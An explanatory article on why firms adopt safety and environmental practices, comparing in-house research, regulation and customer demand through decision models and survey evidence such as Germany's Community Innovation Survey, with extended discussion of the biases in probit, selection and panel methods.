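# What drives firms to adopt safety practices: in-house research, regulation or customer demand

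## How a firm decides to adopt a safety practice

A safety practice is a product feature, process, procedure or organisational rule that lowers the risk of harm to workers, users, the public or the environment. Researchers most often compare three of the many reasons firms adopt such practices: their own research and development, pressure from regulators, and demand from customers. Each is a driver, meaning a factor that makes adoption more likely or investment larger. Much of the evidence concerns pollution control, where economists have studied firms' motives since the 1990s, and some concerns workplace and product safety. The question of what drives adoption now also arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

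Suppose a metalworking shop fits its presses with guards that keep hands from reaching the point where the tool meets the metal. The owner may have been responding to regulation, since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, requires machine guarding and cites firms that lack it. A customer, such as a car maker that audits its suppliers, may have insisted on the guards. Or the shop may have left its presses open because guards slowed them, until its own engineers designed one that did not. The guard would look the same in each case, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

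### The decision rule

A simple rule puts the drivers on one scale. The firm adopts the practice when

R + P + S > C

R is the extra revenue from customers, minus the cost of serving them. P is the penalty the firm avoids, multiplied by the chance of incurring it. S is the firm's own savings and avoided losses, such as less wasted material, fewer stoppages and fewer injury claims. C is the cost of the practice, which depends on what the firm knows how to do.

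Customer demand raises R. Regulation raises P through heavier fines or more frequent inspections. Rules that the firm expects can also encourage adoption, if acting now costs less than refitting the plant later. In-house research mainly lowers C, partly because a firm that does research can more easily use what others have discovered (economists call this absorptive capacity). Research can also raise S by producing a clever design.

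C includes more than the purchase price, because adopting firms must also learn about a technology and adapt it to their own circumstances (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004, *A Tale of Two Market Failures*). A programme in small American metal shops gives an idea of how much the learning matters. Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, had insurers' safety consultants audit each shop, agree a one-year plan with the owner, supply templates for written policies and return to check. In the 160 shops that completed the programme, the average score for guards at the point of operation rose from 67% to 72%. The score for lockout procedures, the steps for shutting a machine down safely before repair, rose from 8% to 33%.

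OSHA's rules applied to these shops before, during and after the programme, and the owners received no exemption from enforcement or discount on their insurance premiums. So the formal penalties and the price of insurance did not change, but finding out what to do took less effort. This is consistent with ignorance having kept C high. But the study had no control group, the owners had agreed to take part, and some of them may have been reluctant to disappoint a consultant sent by their own insurer.

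An invented example, with all amounts covering five years, helps show how the drivers interact. A shop would spend €100,000 on guards and save €30,000 through fewer injuries and stoppages. A large customer would bring orders worth an extra €30,000 after costs if the shop had guards. An inspectorate would have a 30% chance of catching an unguarded shop and imposing a penalty of €150,000, so the expected penalty is €45,000. The shop's engineers could cut the cost of the guards to €65,000.

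| Drivers present | R + P + S | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 | 100 | No |
| Customer demand | 30 + 0 + 30 = 60 | 100 | No |
| Regulation | 0 + 45 + 30 = 75 | 100 | No |
| In-house research | 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 | 65 | No |
| Customer demand and regulation | 30 + 45 + 30 = 105 | 100 | Yes |
| Regulation and in-house research | 0 + 45 + 30 = 75 | 65 | Yes |
| Customer demand and in-house research | 30 + 0 + 30 = 60 | 65 | No |

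No driver is enough alone. Regulation leads to adoption when combined with either customer demand or research, but customer demand and research together fall just short. In the shop that adopted under customer demand and regulation, it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the decision to the customer, because the shop would not have fitted the guard without both. An owner answering a questionnaire might tick either reason or both, and any of these answers would be right. The effect of a driver therefore varies from firm to firm. Doubling a fine changes nothing in a shop that had already decided to fit guards, and it may change nothing in a shop where guards would cost 300.

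The rule assumes that owners know the four amounts, at least roughly. The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde disputed this for environmental practices in 1995. They argued that firms overlook savings because they have little experience with environmental problems, and that well-designed rules can draw attention to improvements that partly or fully pay for themselves. Belin, Horbach and Oltra (2011) take up this idea in *Determinants and Specificities of Eco-innovations*, describing regulation as a way to focus a firm's attention. Many mainstream economists have been sceptical because the argument implies that firms miss profitable improvements until a regulator points them out. If Porter and van der Linde are right even some of the time, regulation changes the owner's estimate of S as well as P, and a practice adopted to comply with a rule may later look like a cost saving.

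### Why firms do too little

Even a well-informed firm counts only the benefits that reach it. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a factory that uses steel and labour sparingly because it has to pay for them, but has no such reason to limit its pollution, because other people bear that cost. Economists call this kind of effect an externality. New technology has a positive externality, because other firms can learn from an invention without paying for all they gain.

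An eco-innovation is usually defined as a product, process or method that is new to the firm and harms the environment less than the relevant alternatives. In *Towards a Theory and Policy of Eco-Innovation*, Rennings (1998) argued that such innovations have a double externality. Other firms copy the knowledge behind the innovation and other people enjoy the cleaner air, so the firm that pays for it receives only part of the return. Later authors usually cite his 2000 article for this argument. Jaffe and colleagues call such technology "doubly underprovided by markets".

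A factory filter shows how the two parts work, again with invented numbers. Designing and installing the first filter costs 100, and other factories can then install the same design for 80 each. Each filter recovers material worth 30 to the factory and saves the neighbours 60 in illness and cleaning. Without regulation, no factory installs one, because it would recover only 30 after spending at least 80.

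If the government charges each factory 60 for the harm that the filter would prevent, copying the filter becomes profitable, with a benefit of 90 and a cost of 80. Designing it still costs 100, so no factory does, and there is nothing to copy. Yet if one factory designed the filter and two others copied it, the total benefit would be 270 and the total cost 260. A patent might solve this problem, since designing the filter would be profitable if each of the other two paid a licence fee of slightly more than 5. But patents protect inventions imperfectly, and Jaffe and colleagues conclude that governments probably need to give new technology some direct support in addition to environmental policy, though they still regard policy aimed at emissions as typically the most important single element.

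The argument has limits. Rennings notes that the double externality would vanish if polluters paid the full cost of their pollution, leaving only the copying problem that every inventor has. In theory, firms can also spend too much on research, because each hopes to take profits from its rivals, but Jaffe and colleagues judge that the evidence suggests spillovers outweigh this effect. The argument may be especially strong for clean technology. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a literature summary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, reports some evidence that clean technology has larger spillovers than dirty technology.

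The argument also does not apply in the same way to every kind of safety. A factory's neighbours usually have no contract with it, but its workers do. They can claim compensation, ask for higher wages or leave, so the owner bears some of the harm from an unguarded press. An unsafe product often harms the buyer, who may refuse to buy it if they can tell it is unsafe.

Customers should therefore be willing to pay for safety that benefits them, but pay little for safety that mostly benefits strangers. Horbach and Rammer (2026), in *Which Government Subsidies Are Relevant for Eco-Innovation?*, similarly expect products that save the user energy to fetch a higher price. They are less sure about longer-lasting products, because customers buy fewer of them and may not pay enough extra to make up for the lost sales.

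Regulation should matter more for eco-innovation than for innovation in general, because it puts a price on harm that the firm would otherwise ignore. Rennings called this the regulatory push/pull effect and held that new technology and market demand alone did not seem strong enough to drive eco-innovation. However, *Eco-innovation drivers, barriers and effects*, which uses German survey data, attributes much importance to expected demand, energy and resource costs, reputation and industry standards, but only limited importance to public policy. The two positions are partly compatible, because firms under lax rules will adopt mainly what pays for itself, and policy will then look unimportant in a survey of what they adopted.

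German data give weak support to the theory that practices that pay for themselves are more common. Horbach and Rammer class lower energy use as profitable for the firm, and replacing dangerous substances or reducing emissions other than carbon dioxide as bringing it little profit. In 2024, 10.5% of firms reported a process change that cut energy use with a significant environmental benefit, while 3.5% reported one that replaced dangerous substances and 4.4% one that reduced the other emissions. But many firms have no dangerous substances to replace. The pattern was also weaker in 2020, when more firms had reduced other emissions (7.7%) than had reduced their use of materials (5.3%), although using less material saves money.

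### Inventing, adopting, investing and carrying out

"Adoption" can refer to several different steps. Someone invents a practice, and a firm takes it up, often years later and often from a supplier. The firm may invest a little or a lot in it, and its staff may carry it out in earnest or only on paper. Each step has its own costs and rewards, so a driver can affect one without affecting the others.

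Rave and Goetzke, in work for the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found that different factors matter for adopting technology and for inventing it. Cost pressure and strict, predictable environmental policy were important drivers when firms adopted technology that was already known in principle. More far-reaching, patented inventions were associated with the prospect of new markets and with government subsidies. Belin and colleagues likewise cite earlier research in which policies that stimulate demand affected the spread of environmental technology more than its invention. Whether a study finds that regulation drives innovation therefore depends a good deal on whether the researchers counted patents or purchases.

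Kesidou and Demirel (2012), in *On the drivers of eco-innovations*, analysed 1,566 British firms that had answered a government survey on environmental spending in 2006. Demand factors, which included customers' requirements and society's expectations, affected whether a firm undertook eco-innovation but had no detectable effect on how much it invested. That amount depended instead on cost savings, the firm's organisational capabilities and stricter regulation. Kesidou and Demirel suggest that firms do the minimum that satisfies customers and society. In the decision rule, a buyer who asks only whether a supplier has an environmental programme adds the same amount to R whether the programme is cheap or thorough.

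Real implementation is the hardest of the four to observe, and machine guards are again an example. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 safety experts in Germany and examined some 200 machines whose guards had been bridged or removed. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of the German statutory accident insurers, the experts' answers implied that guards were bypassed permanently or some of the time on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. People bypassed them to make work simpler or faster. Most of the machines concerned were recently built and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

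EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) summarises a later survey of 840 safety specialists, which still put the share above a quarter and found that management mostly tolerated the practice. Both figures are specialists' estimates, not counts of machines, so the fall from 37% may not be real. They are still high for a country where the law requires manufacturers and operators to prevent such tampering. This is probably because manufacturers and workers have different incentives. A manufacturer needs the guard to sell the machine, and an inspector can see whether it is there, but a worker on a late shift saves time by opening it, usually with nobody watching. A study that records only whether machines have guards would count all of these factories as adopters.

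### Rival drivers

Influences other than research, regulation and customers also affect adoption, and a comparison that leaves them out will attribute some of their effects to these three. Cost savings are the most obvious omission. When Horbach and Rammer analysed German firms that had introduced eco-innovations, 27.3% of them rated high energy or material costs as a highly important driver in 2024, almost the same share as for existing environmental regulations (27.7%). The share was 14.3% for reputation and 13.6% for voluntary agreements and industry standards. *Determinants of eco-innovation at the firm level* (Horbach, 2019), a literature review, also lists environmental management systems and information from outside the firm.

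Accidents affect adoption mainly by changing the owner's expectations. The owner of a shop that has never had an amputation may expect a safety practice to prevent almost no loss, and one injury, even at a neighbouring firm, can quickly change that estimate. Employees also influence the decision because they know where the hazards are and can press for changes. Among the American metal shops, those that set up a joint safety committee of workers and managers during the programme improved their safety management score by 24 percentage points, compared with 9 in shops that never had one. Some of that gap surely reflects differences between owners, since those who agree to a committee are probably keener on safety to begin with.

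Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. They also give advice, and Parker and colleagues cite insurers' staff as the most common source of safety information for small businesses. Competition can lead a firm to copy a rival's safety feature so as not to lose customers, or to drop a costly practice because a rival without it sells more cheaply.

The three main drivers also act through several of these influences. An insurer may insist on machine guards because the law requires it to compensate injured workers. A firm may protect its reputation because it fears losing customers, and an industry may write a standard to avoid a stricter law. A researcher who compares only firms under equal pressure from their insurers will miss any part of the law's effect that came through insurers, and will therefore underestimate how much regulation matters.

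## How surveys of firms measure the drivers

Much of the evidence on why firms adopt cleaner practices comes from questionnaires. In Europe the main one is the Community Innovation Survey (CIS), which national institutes carry out every two years for the European Commission. It follows the Oslo Manual, a guide to innovation statistics from the OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

The German part is also a panel, meaning that it surveys the same firms repeatedly. Rammer and Schubert (2026) describe its design in *Dokumentation zur Innovationserhebung 2025*. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, has surveyed firms every year since 1993, alternating between a short and a long questionnaire. In years with the long questionnaire, it adds topics such as environmental innovation, enlarges the sample and draws new firms to replace those that have dropped out. The 2025 survey,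 which used the long questionnaire, is called CIS 2024 after the year it reports on.

For that wave, ZEW used a stratified random sample, sorting firms into groups and drawing at random within each group. The sample had 44,106 firms, and Horbach and Rammer give a net response rate of 32.9%, so at most about 14,500 firms responded.

The questionnaire lists seven ways a new process can benefit the environment and four ways a new product can. For each, the firm reports whether it introduced such an innovation in the past three years and whether the benefit was significant or minor. In 2024, 26.8% of firms had at least one eco-innovation with a significant benefit. Firms with eco-innovations then rate the importance of nine possible drivers. Four concern government policy: existing regulations, existing taxes, expected regulations or taxes, and subsidies. Two concern buyers: demand for eco-friendly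 products and the requirements of public procurement. The other three are reputation, voluntary agreements and industry standards, and the cost of energy or raw materials.

### Asking for reasons and comparing firms

Researchers can use such data to count how many adopters name each driver. The German driver ratings for 2024 come from such counts, and drivers reported this way are called stated drivers. Researchers can also set aside the firms' reasons and compare adopters with other firms, to see whether adopters more often do research, sell to demanding customers or face strict rules.

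Asking owners and comparing factories can give different answers without either method being wrong. If a law applies equally to every factory in a country, most owners may name it as a reason, but a comparison will show no effect because there are no factories without the law to compare against. The reverse tends to happen with in-house research. An owner explaining why the shop fitted guards will probably mention the inspector or the customer and forget the engineer who made the guards affordable, although a comparison might show that shops with engineers adopt them more often.

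Many studies combine the methods by using a firm's stated answer as one of the factors in the comparison. This is convenient because the answer is already in the data, but it causes some of the problems described below.

### The probit model

In the decision rule of the previous section, a firm adopts a practice when R + P + S is greater than C. A researcher can observe some of what shapes that balance, such as the firm's size and whether it does research, but much of it stays hidden. The probit model treats the hidden part as a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of adoption is then

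Prob(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(x'β)

Y is 1 if the firm adopts and 0 if it does not. The firm's observed characteristics are x, and β contains a weight, or coefficient, for each. The score x'β is the sum of the characteristics, each multiplied by its weight. The function Φ converts this score into the probability of adoption, which is the share of the bell curve that lies below the score. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 1 means 84% and −1 means 16%. A computer finds the weights that make the observed pattern of adoption most likely.

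A coefficient is measured in units of the score, so it can't be read directly as percentage points. Suppose that facing a regulation has a coefficient of 0.8. For a firm with a 39% chance of adopting, regulation raises the score from about −0.28 to 0.52 and the probability to 70%. For a firm with a 5% chance, it raises the score from about −1.64 to −0.84, but the probability only reaches 20%. A firm that starts at 95% would go to 99%.

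The marginal effect is the change in probability, so here it is 31, 15 or 4 percentage points depending on where the firm starts. For a yes-or-no factor with coefficient b, it is

Φ(score + b) − Φ(score)

The marginal effect of a factor that varies continuously, such as the number of employees, is its coefficient multiplied by the height of the bell curve at the firm's score. Researchers usually publish a single figure for each factor, either averaged over all firms or calculated for a typical one. That figure describes their sample, so a marginal effect of 31 percentage points in a sample where four firms in ten adopt would be badly misleading for an industry where one in twenty does.

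### French and German industry compared

Belin and colleagues applied this model to CIS data for 2002 to 2004 to find what distinguished eco-innovators from other innovating industrial firms. They could not legally pool the French and German data, so they estimated the model separately for 3,421 French and 1,464 German firms.

The French questionnaire had a single question covering effects on the environment, health and safety. To make the countries comparable, the researchers combined these effects in the German data too. A firm counted as an eco-innovator if its innovations had a high or medium effect on either the environment or health and safety. 52% of the French firms and 40% of the German ones were eco-innovators. The researchers also ran the German model with environmental effects alone, which reduced the share of eco-innovators to 29%.

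The table gives the marginal effects for some of the factors. An asterisk marks those that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Factor | France | Germany | Germany, environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation helped fulfil regulations and standards | +0.54* | +0.31* | +0.22* |
| Innovation reduced material or energy costs | +0.30* | +0.26* | +0.27* |
| Innovation increased market share | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.08* |
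| Firm does in-house research | −0.11* | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Firm received public financial aid | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Environmental share of the sector's investment (per percentage point) | −0.04 | +0.03* | +0.02* |

Regulation has the largest effect in the two main models, followed by cost savings. Innovators that said their innovations helped meet regulations were more likely to be eco-innovators than otherwise similar innovators that did not, by 54 percentage points in France and 31 in Germany. In-house research has a negative effect in France and practically none in Germany. The models include no direct measure of whether customers wanted cleaner or safer products. The nearest substitute is a larger market share, which could have many other causes.

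In the German models, the effect of regulation falls from 31 to 22 percentage points when health and safety are left out, although Belin and colleagues consider the two models much alike. The lower starting rate explains little of this drop, because a coefficient of 0.8 would still raise a 29% rate to about 60%. Some of the association in the main model therefore probably comes from workplace or product safety, and citing the 31 points as a result about pollution overstates the finding.

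The study is also more informative about developing new products and processes than about buying them. Its data leave out processes that a firm took over from someone else, which is how firms usually adopt many safety practices.

### Which firms are compared

The negative effect of research in France looks odd, because research ought to make new practices cheaper. Belin and colleagues suggest that eco-innovators rely on knowledge from outside sources, such as universities and consultants, and do not need their own research to absorb it. The comparison group may also explain the result, because all the firms in the sample are innovators, and research may help firms become innovators.

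Suppose there are 1,000 firms with in-house research and 1,000 without. Of the firms with research, 600 innovate and 240 of these eco-innovate. Of the firms without, 200 innovate and 100 of these eco-innovate. The rate of eco-innovation is higher for firms with research when all firms are counted (24% against 10%), but lower when only innovators are counted (40% against 50%). Both comparisons are correct, but only the first helps show whether more research would lead to more eco-innovation, and only if the two groups of firms are otherwise alike.

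The German panel has a similar pattern. When Horbach and Rammer compared firms that had a significant eco-innovation with all other firms, research raised the probability of having one by 10.8 percentage points. Among firms with some eco-innovation, research raised the probability of being active in a particular field, such as energy saving or recycling, by between about 2 and 6 points. The outcome changed along with the comparison group, so the difference between these effects cannot be attributed entirely to the comparison group.

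The other factors in the French model, which include patents, new products, information from inside the firm and cooperation on research, may matter too. A firm's research may lead to eco-innovation through these factors, and holding them fixed removes that part of its effect. The remaining effect, from research that produces no patent, new product or useful information, is probably small. Also, 83% of the French firms did some research, which leaves few firms that did none to compare them with. The survey question did not separate research on safety or the environment from other research.

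### Whether a firm adopts and how much it invests

The probit model treats a firm that spends €5,000 on a filter the same as one that spends €5 million. A researcher who wants to explain the amount can get the wrong answer by comparing spending only among adopters.

Suppose two regions have 100 factories each, and in each region 20 owners are keen on clean production and the rest are reluctant. Under lax rules, only the keen owners adopt, investing €70,000 each. Under strict rules, the keen owners invest €90,000 each, and 60 reluctant owners also adopt, investing €40,000 each. Average investment per adopter is then only €52,500 under strict rules, so the rules appear to reduce investment even though no factory invests less because of them.

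A selection model, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, deals with this by using two equations:

The firm adopts if z'γ + u > 0

Investment = x'β + e, which the researcher sees only for adopters

The characteristics z affect whether the firm adopts, and x affects how much it invests. The hidden influences u and e are usually related, because an owner who is unusually keen to adopt is also likely to spend more. Average investment among adopters is therefore

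x'β + ρσ × φ(z'γ) / Φ(z'γ)

where ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the spread of e, and φ is the height of the bell curve. The added term is largest for firms that seemed unlikely to adopt, since only a very keen owner would have done so there. Including it in the equation corrects for the keenness of the adopters.

The two equations let a driver have a different effect at each stage. Kesidou and Demirel used this type of model and found that demand had a detectable effect only at the first stage. The correction works well only if some factor affects the decision to adopt without affecting the amount. Such a factor is hard to find, and without one the result depends on the assumption that the hidden influences follow a bell curve, which nobody can check directly.

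### Panels, outside measures and instruments

Panel data can correct some of the faults in surveys by letting researchers compare a firm with its earlier self. A fixed-effects model removes the effect of any characteristic of a firm that stays constant, whether or not anyone has measured it, but firms whose behaviour never changes contribute nothing to the estimates. Rave, Goetzke and Larch (2011), in *The Determinants of Environmental Innovations and Patenting*, surveyed German manufacturers in 2007 and again in 2009, and 627 firms answered both times. Of these, 11.4% became eco-innovators and 12.0% stopped, so only about 147 firms would have contributed to a fixed-effects estimate.

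Rave and colleagues therefore used random effects, as did Horbach and Rammer, who had only two or three waves of data. A random-effects model gives each firm its own constant leaning towards adoption, v, so that the probability of adoption becomes Φ(x'β + v). It assumes that this leaning is unrelated to the factors in x. If the same careful managers both pay for research and buy cleaner machines, the assumption fails and the model attributes the managers' effect to research. Horbach and Rammer do not claim that their results are causal.

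Outside measures of regulatory stringency use information such as inspection records or the legal limit on an emission instead of the firm's own opinion. The last row of the table above is one such measure, based on the theory that sectors under stricter rules devote more of their investment to the environment.

An instrument is something that shifts a driver but affects adoption in no other way. Suppose a government offers a tax credit for research in some regions only, and chooses the regions by lot. In those regions the share of firms doing research ends up 10 percentage points higher than elsewhere, and the share adopting a safety practice 2 points higher. If the credit worked only through research, the effect of research is

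0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20

or 20 percentage points, for the firms that the credit persuaded to start. But if some firms spent the money directly on safety equipment, the calculation credits research with purchases it had nothing to do with. No statistical test can rule this out completely.

### When one person reports both the driver and the result

In the study of France and Germany, "regulation" means that the innovation helped the firm to meet regulations or standards. Respondents rated this effect and the innovation's environmental and safety effects in the same questionnaire, on the same scale. This can cause common-source bias, because a respondent who is proud of a new process may rate all its effects highly, making the two ratings correlated even if regulation had no influence.

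The wording adds a second difficulty, because an innovation can help a firm to fulfil regulations even if that was not a motive for it. Belin and colleagues argue that such cases are rare, but a bakery might install a more efficient oven to save gas and find that its emissions now fall below a legal limit. Its manager could truthfully report that the oven reduced pollution, saved energy and helped to fulfil regulations, although the bakery would have bought it without the regulation.

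The researchers acknowledge that their regulation variable is subjective, so they added the sector's environmental investment as an outside measure. In Germany, each extra percentage point of environmental investment in the sector is associated with a 3-point higher probability of eco-innovation. They detected no effect in France, although the French firms' own answers gave regulation the larger role. The outside measure therefore supports the firms' answers only in Germany.

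However, this measure gives all firms in a sector the same value, and the researchers left out the separate sector controls that other studies include. It could therefore reflect any difference between, say, chemicals and furniture. Two outside measures can also give different results. In American data that Rave and colleagues summarise, Brunnermeier and Cohen (2003) found slightly more environmental patents in industries where spending on pollution abatement had risen, but no effect from more monitoring and enforcement.

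Panel data would remove the effect of a respondent's consistent tendency to give high ratings, provided the same person answered each time. They would not help if a successful project made the manager more enthusiastic about everything that year. An instrumental variable from outside the questionnaire can correct for this bias in the measured driver, but only if it does not also affect the respondent's mood.

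Another solution is to measure the outcome from a source other than the firm's own report. Rave and colleagues matched their respondents to 72,045 patents, searched the abstracts for about 300 environmental terms and then read the matching abstracts. This left 2,813 probable eco-patents belonging to 162 firms. Respondents' moods could not affect these counts, but patents record only inventions, so the counts miss equipment that a factory buys, such as a filter.

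### Firms that never get the question

Firms that have introduced no eco-innovation do not rate the drivers, so the ratings are easy to misread. For example, if 40 of the 200 workshops covered by a rule comply, and 30 of those 40 name the rule as their main reason, a survey of adopters would find that regulation was the main driver for 75%. But the rule led at most 30 of the 200 workshops, or 15%, to comply, and the survey would leave out the 160 that did not.

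The driver models of Horbach and Rammer include only firms with some eco-innovation, so they cannot show whether regulation led firms with none to start. They can still be used to test whether firms that rate regulation highly are more likely to report a significant environmental benefit than a minor one.

Following firms over time helps only with those that adopt later, and even they give their reasons after adopting. Outside measures, such as legal limits and inspection records, are much more useful because they also exist for firms that never adopted. An instrumental variable is useful for the same reason if the researcher has data on non-adopters, but it cannot supply the ratings those firms never gave.

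Surveys can also ask both innovators and non-innovators what hinders innovation. When Rave and colleagues did this, non-innovators reported a lack of customer demand more often than innovators did. About a quarter of firms skipped the question, some because they thought it irrelevant.

### Hidden causes and reversed ones

Omitted factors bias the estimates when they affect both a driver and adoption. A foreign parent company might pay for a laboratory at its German subsidiary and also require the subsidiary to meet the parent's emission standards. If the data don't record ownership, the laboratory will appear to have caused the cleaner production.

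A fixed-effects model removes the influence of an unobserved parent company if the parent and its standards stayed the same throughout, but not if a new parent bought the plant between two surveys and brought in both the laboratory and the standards. Outside measures of stringency let the researcher control for regulation, but not for the unobserved owner. An instrument can separate the effect of research from that of the owner if it is unrelated to ownership. The regional tax credit would not meet this condition if foreign companies had moved to the favoured regions to collect it.

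Reverse causation occurs when adoption affects the driver. A firm that has bought a cleaner process may start doing research to improve it. A firm that has fitted filters may lobby for a law that forces its rivals to buy them too. A researcher with one survey covering three years cannot tell whether the adoption or the driver came first.

Even an outside measure of how strict regulation is can partly reflect adoption itself. A sector's environmental investment, for example, rises when its factories install filters. Rave and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier American research that relied on abatement spending. Legal limits are a better measure in this respect, unless lobbying has influenced them.

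With panel data, a researcher can use last year's value of a driver to explain this year's adoption, as Horbach and Rammer do for firm size and credit rating. This helps, but it fails when firms plan ahead, for instance if a company hires engineers this year because it already plans to change its process next year. Instrumental variables are designed to deal with reverse causation and are the strongest remedy when a good one exists. A researcher would need at least three instruments to study research, customer demand and regulation together.

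### Flattering answers and missing firms

Survey answers can make a firm look good or bad, especially on workplace safety, where answering "no" may mean admitting to breaking the law. EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024 Quality report* (2025) describes a survey of 41,458 workplaces in 30 European countries, conducted mostly by telephone. In the survey, 70.5% of owners, directors and site managers said their workplace regularly carried out risk assessments, compared with 87.6% of managers who had specific safety duties.

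The second group may have been defending its own work or may have known more about it. Workplaces that appoint such managers may also really do more assessments. EU-OSHA considers these possibilities and concludes that there is no reliable outside benchmark for measuring the exaggeration. Some respondents were evidently candid, because the reported rates for even legally required practices were well below 100%.

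Comparing each firm with itself over time removes the effect of exaggeration only if the firm exaggerates by the same amount each time. Using an outside measure of stringency may even increase the bias, because a firm facing strict inspectors has more reason to claim that it complies. Reported adoption can then rise with enforcement while actual adoption stays the same. An instrumental variable for enforcement would produce the same false effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking the practice itself, either by visiting the plant or by examining the machine.

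A manager may also give the more flattering motive, saying that the firm protected its workers because it cares about its reputation rather than because an inspector threatened a fine. Visiting the plant does not help researchers tell which motive was the real one.

Non-response raises a similar difficulty, because firms with little to report may be less willing to take part. In the 2024 wave, 32.9% of the German sample answered. Suppose for simplicity that 26.8% is the raw share of eco-innovators among them. The share in the whole sample would then be about 9% if none of the other firms had eco-innovated, and about 76% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate alone does not rule them out.

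Weighting the answers by size and industry corrects for a shortage of small builders, for example, but not for a shortage of small builders who dislike safety rules. In its pilot, EU-OSHA included a few questions for workplaces that refused the interview, to find out how they differed from those that took part. Only 16% of those asked answered, and the agency dropped the questions from the main survey.

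Rave and colleagues had a response rate of 12%. To check whether non-respondents differed, they used firms that answered only after a reminder as a stand-in for firms that never answered. The share of eco-innovators was 10% lower among these late respondents, but their ratings of the drivers were not significantly different. This suggests that non-response inflated the share of eco-innovators more than it distorted the ratings of the drivers, although firms that never answered may still differ from those that answered late.

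Their patent data allow another check, because patents are also recorded for firms that did not reply. About 45% of all the firms they contacted had at least one patent, compared with 43% of those that replied, so the survey does not seem to have attracted mainly inventive firms. Panel data can similarly show what firms were like before they dropped out, but don't cover firms that never joined. Outside measures of regulation can show whether strictly regulated firms reply more often. If surveyors send extra reminders to randomly chosen firms, they can use the reminders as an instrument for responding, since the reminders affect which firms reply without changing which ones adopted safety practices.

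### Questionnaires that leave out research

The German questionnaire lists nine drivers, but the firm's own research is not one of them. If a manufacturer's chemists invent a coating without toxic solvents, its manager can name regulation, demand or costs as a driver, but not the chemists' research. The ratings therefore do not rank all causes, and the absence of research from them is not evidence that it hardly matters.

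Firms rate regulation and demand as drivers in the questionnaire, but not in-house research. Repeating the questionnaire in a panel or measuring regulation better would not fill this gap. Comparing firms can fill part of it, because the survey records elsewhere whether a firm does research. An instrument such as the regional tax credit could then help to show whether research causes adoption, but it would not provide a rating of research to compare with those for regulation and demand.

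Adding in-house research as an answer option would improve these surveys, and Rave and colleagues came closer by including technological leadership among the objectives a firm could choose. The extra option might not be enough, because people who explain a decision usually leave out what made it feasible. It might be better to ask firms whether they would have adopted the practice at the same time if their own staff had not worked on it.

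## What surveys find when the drivers are compared

German firms that adopt cleaner practices name existing regulation and the cost of energy and materials far more often than customer demand. Horbach and Rammer looked at firms that had introduced an eco-innovation in the three years up to 2020 or 2024, and counted how many rated each driver in the German questionnaire as highly important.

| Driver rated highly important | 2020 | 2024 |
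|---|---|---|
| Existing environmental regulations | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| High cost of energy or raw materials | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| Expected regulations or taxes | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Reputation | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Voluntary agreements, industry standards | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Existing environmental taxes | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Subsidies | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Demand for eco-friendly products | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Public procurement requirements | 5.7% | 6.0% |

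A firm could give the highest rating to any number of the nine drivers, or to none. The shares for 2024 add up to about 135%, so each firm gave that rating to about 1.35 drivers on average. Even existing regulation was highly important to little more than a quarter of the firms. Some of the others probably adopted a cleaner practice as a by-product of ordinary investment, such as replacing a worn-out machine with one that used less electricity.

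The ratings barely changed between 2020 and 2024, although Germany had an energy crisis in 2022. The share of firms naming energy and material costs rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The crisis may have led to fewer lasting changes than expected. The share of all firms reporting a process change with a significant energy saving was 9.8% in 2020, 7.1% in 2022 and 10.5% in 2024.

The wording of the questionnaire probably makes customers look less important than they are. The item on customers covers only demand for eco-friendly products. If a car maker requires its suppliers to follow an environmental standard, a supplier may well report this under industry standards. Demand from government purchasers is a separate item. In addition, many eco-innovations are changes to a production process, which the buyer never sees.

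### Comparing adopters with each other

Horbach and Rammer also tested whether firms that name a driver are more likely to have an eco-innovation with a significant environmental benefit. They used a probit model for each of eleven types of eco-innovation, with 6,811 observations from the 2020 and 2024 surveys.

The researchers left out non-adopters because only adopters rate the drivers, so including non-adopters would have made regulation seem to guarantee adoption. All eleven models have the same number of observations, so the comparison group for each type of innovation must include some firms that had innovated only in other ways.

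A firm also rates the drivers once, for all its eco-innovations together. A factory that installs solar panels to cut its electricity bill and replaces a solvent to comply with a new rule will name both reasons, and the model will link both reasons to both changes. The estimates therefore probably understate how much the drivers differ between types of eco-innovation.

Firms that rated existing regulation highly were 2 to 5 points more likely to have a significant innovation in every type except replacing fossil energy with renewables, one of the eleven types. Demand for eco-friendly products had an effect of 3 to 10 points on the four types of product innovation, but no significant effect at the 5% level on any of the seven types of process innovation. Expected regulation had no detectable effect on any type, although 18.2% of firms had called it highly important in 2024. This may be because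 firms that expect stricter rules usually face strict rules already, so expected regulation explains little once the model also includes existing regulation.

Some of the results are hard to take at face value. Reputation had a positive effect on all eleven types of eco-innovation, and energy and material costs had a positive effect on ten. Those ten include longer-lasting products, though it isn't obvious why a high electricity bill would lead a firm to make its products more durable. Firms with many eco-innovations may simply tick more reasons in the survey, in which case part of the apparent effect of every driver, including regulation, comes from how these firms answer.

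For products that use less energy, the regressions also seem to contradict the ratings. Demand has the largest effect of all nine drivers (9.6 points, against 5.3 for regulation), but only about 9% of firms in the two surveys rated it highly, compared with 27.5% for regulation. If the effects were causal, demand would raise the share of these firms with such a product by about 0.9 points (9.6 × 0.09) and regulation by about 1.5 (5.3 × 0.275). Regulation would matter more overall because it reaches more firms, even though demand would make a greater difference to a firm that experiences it.

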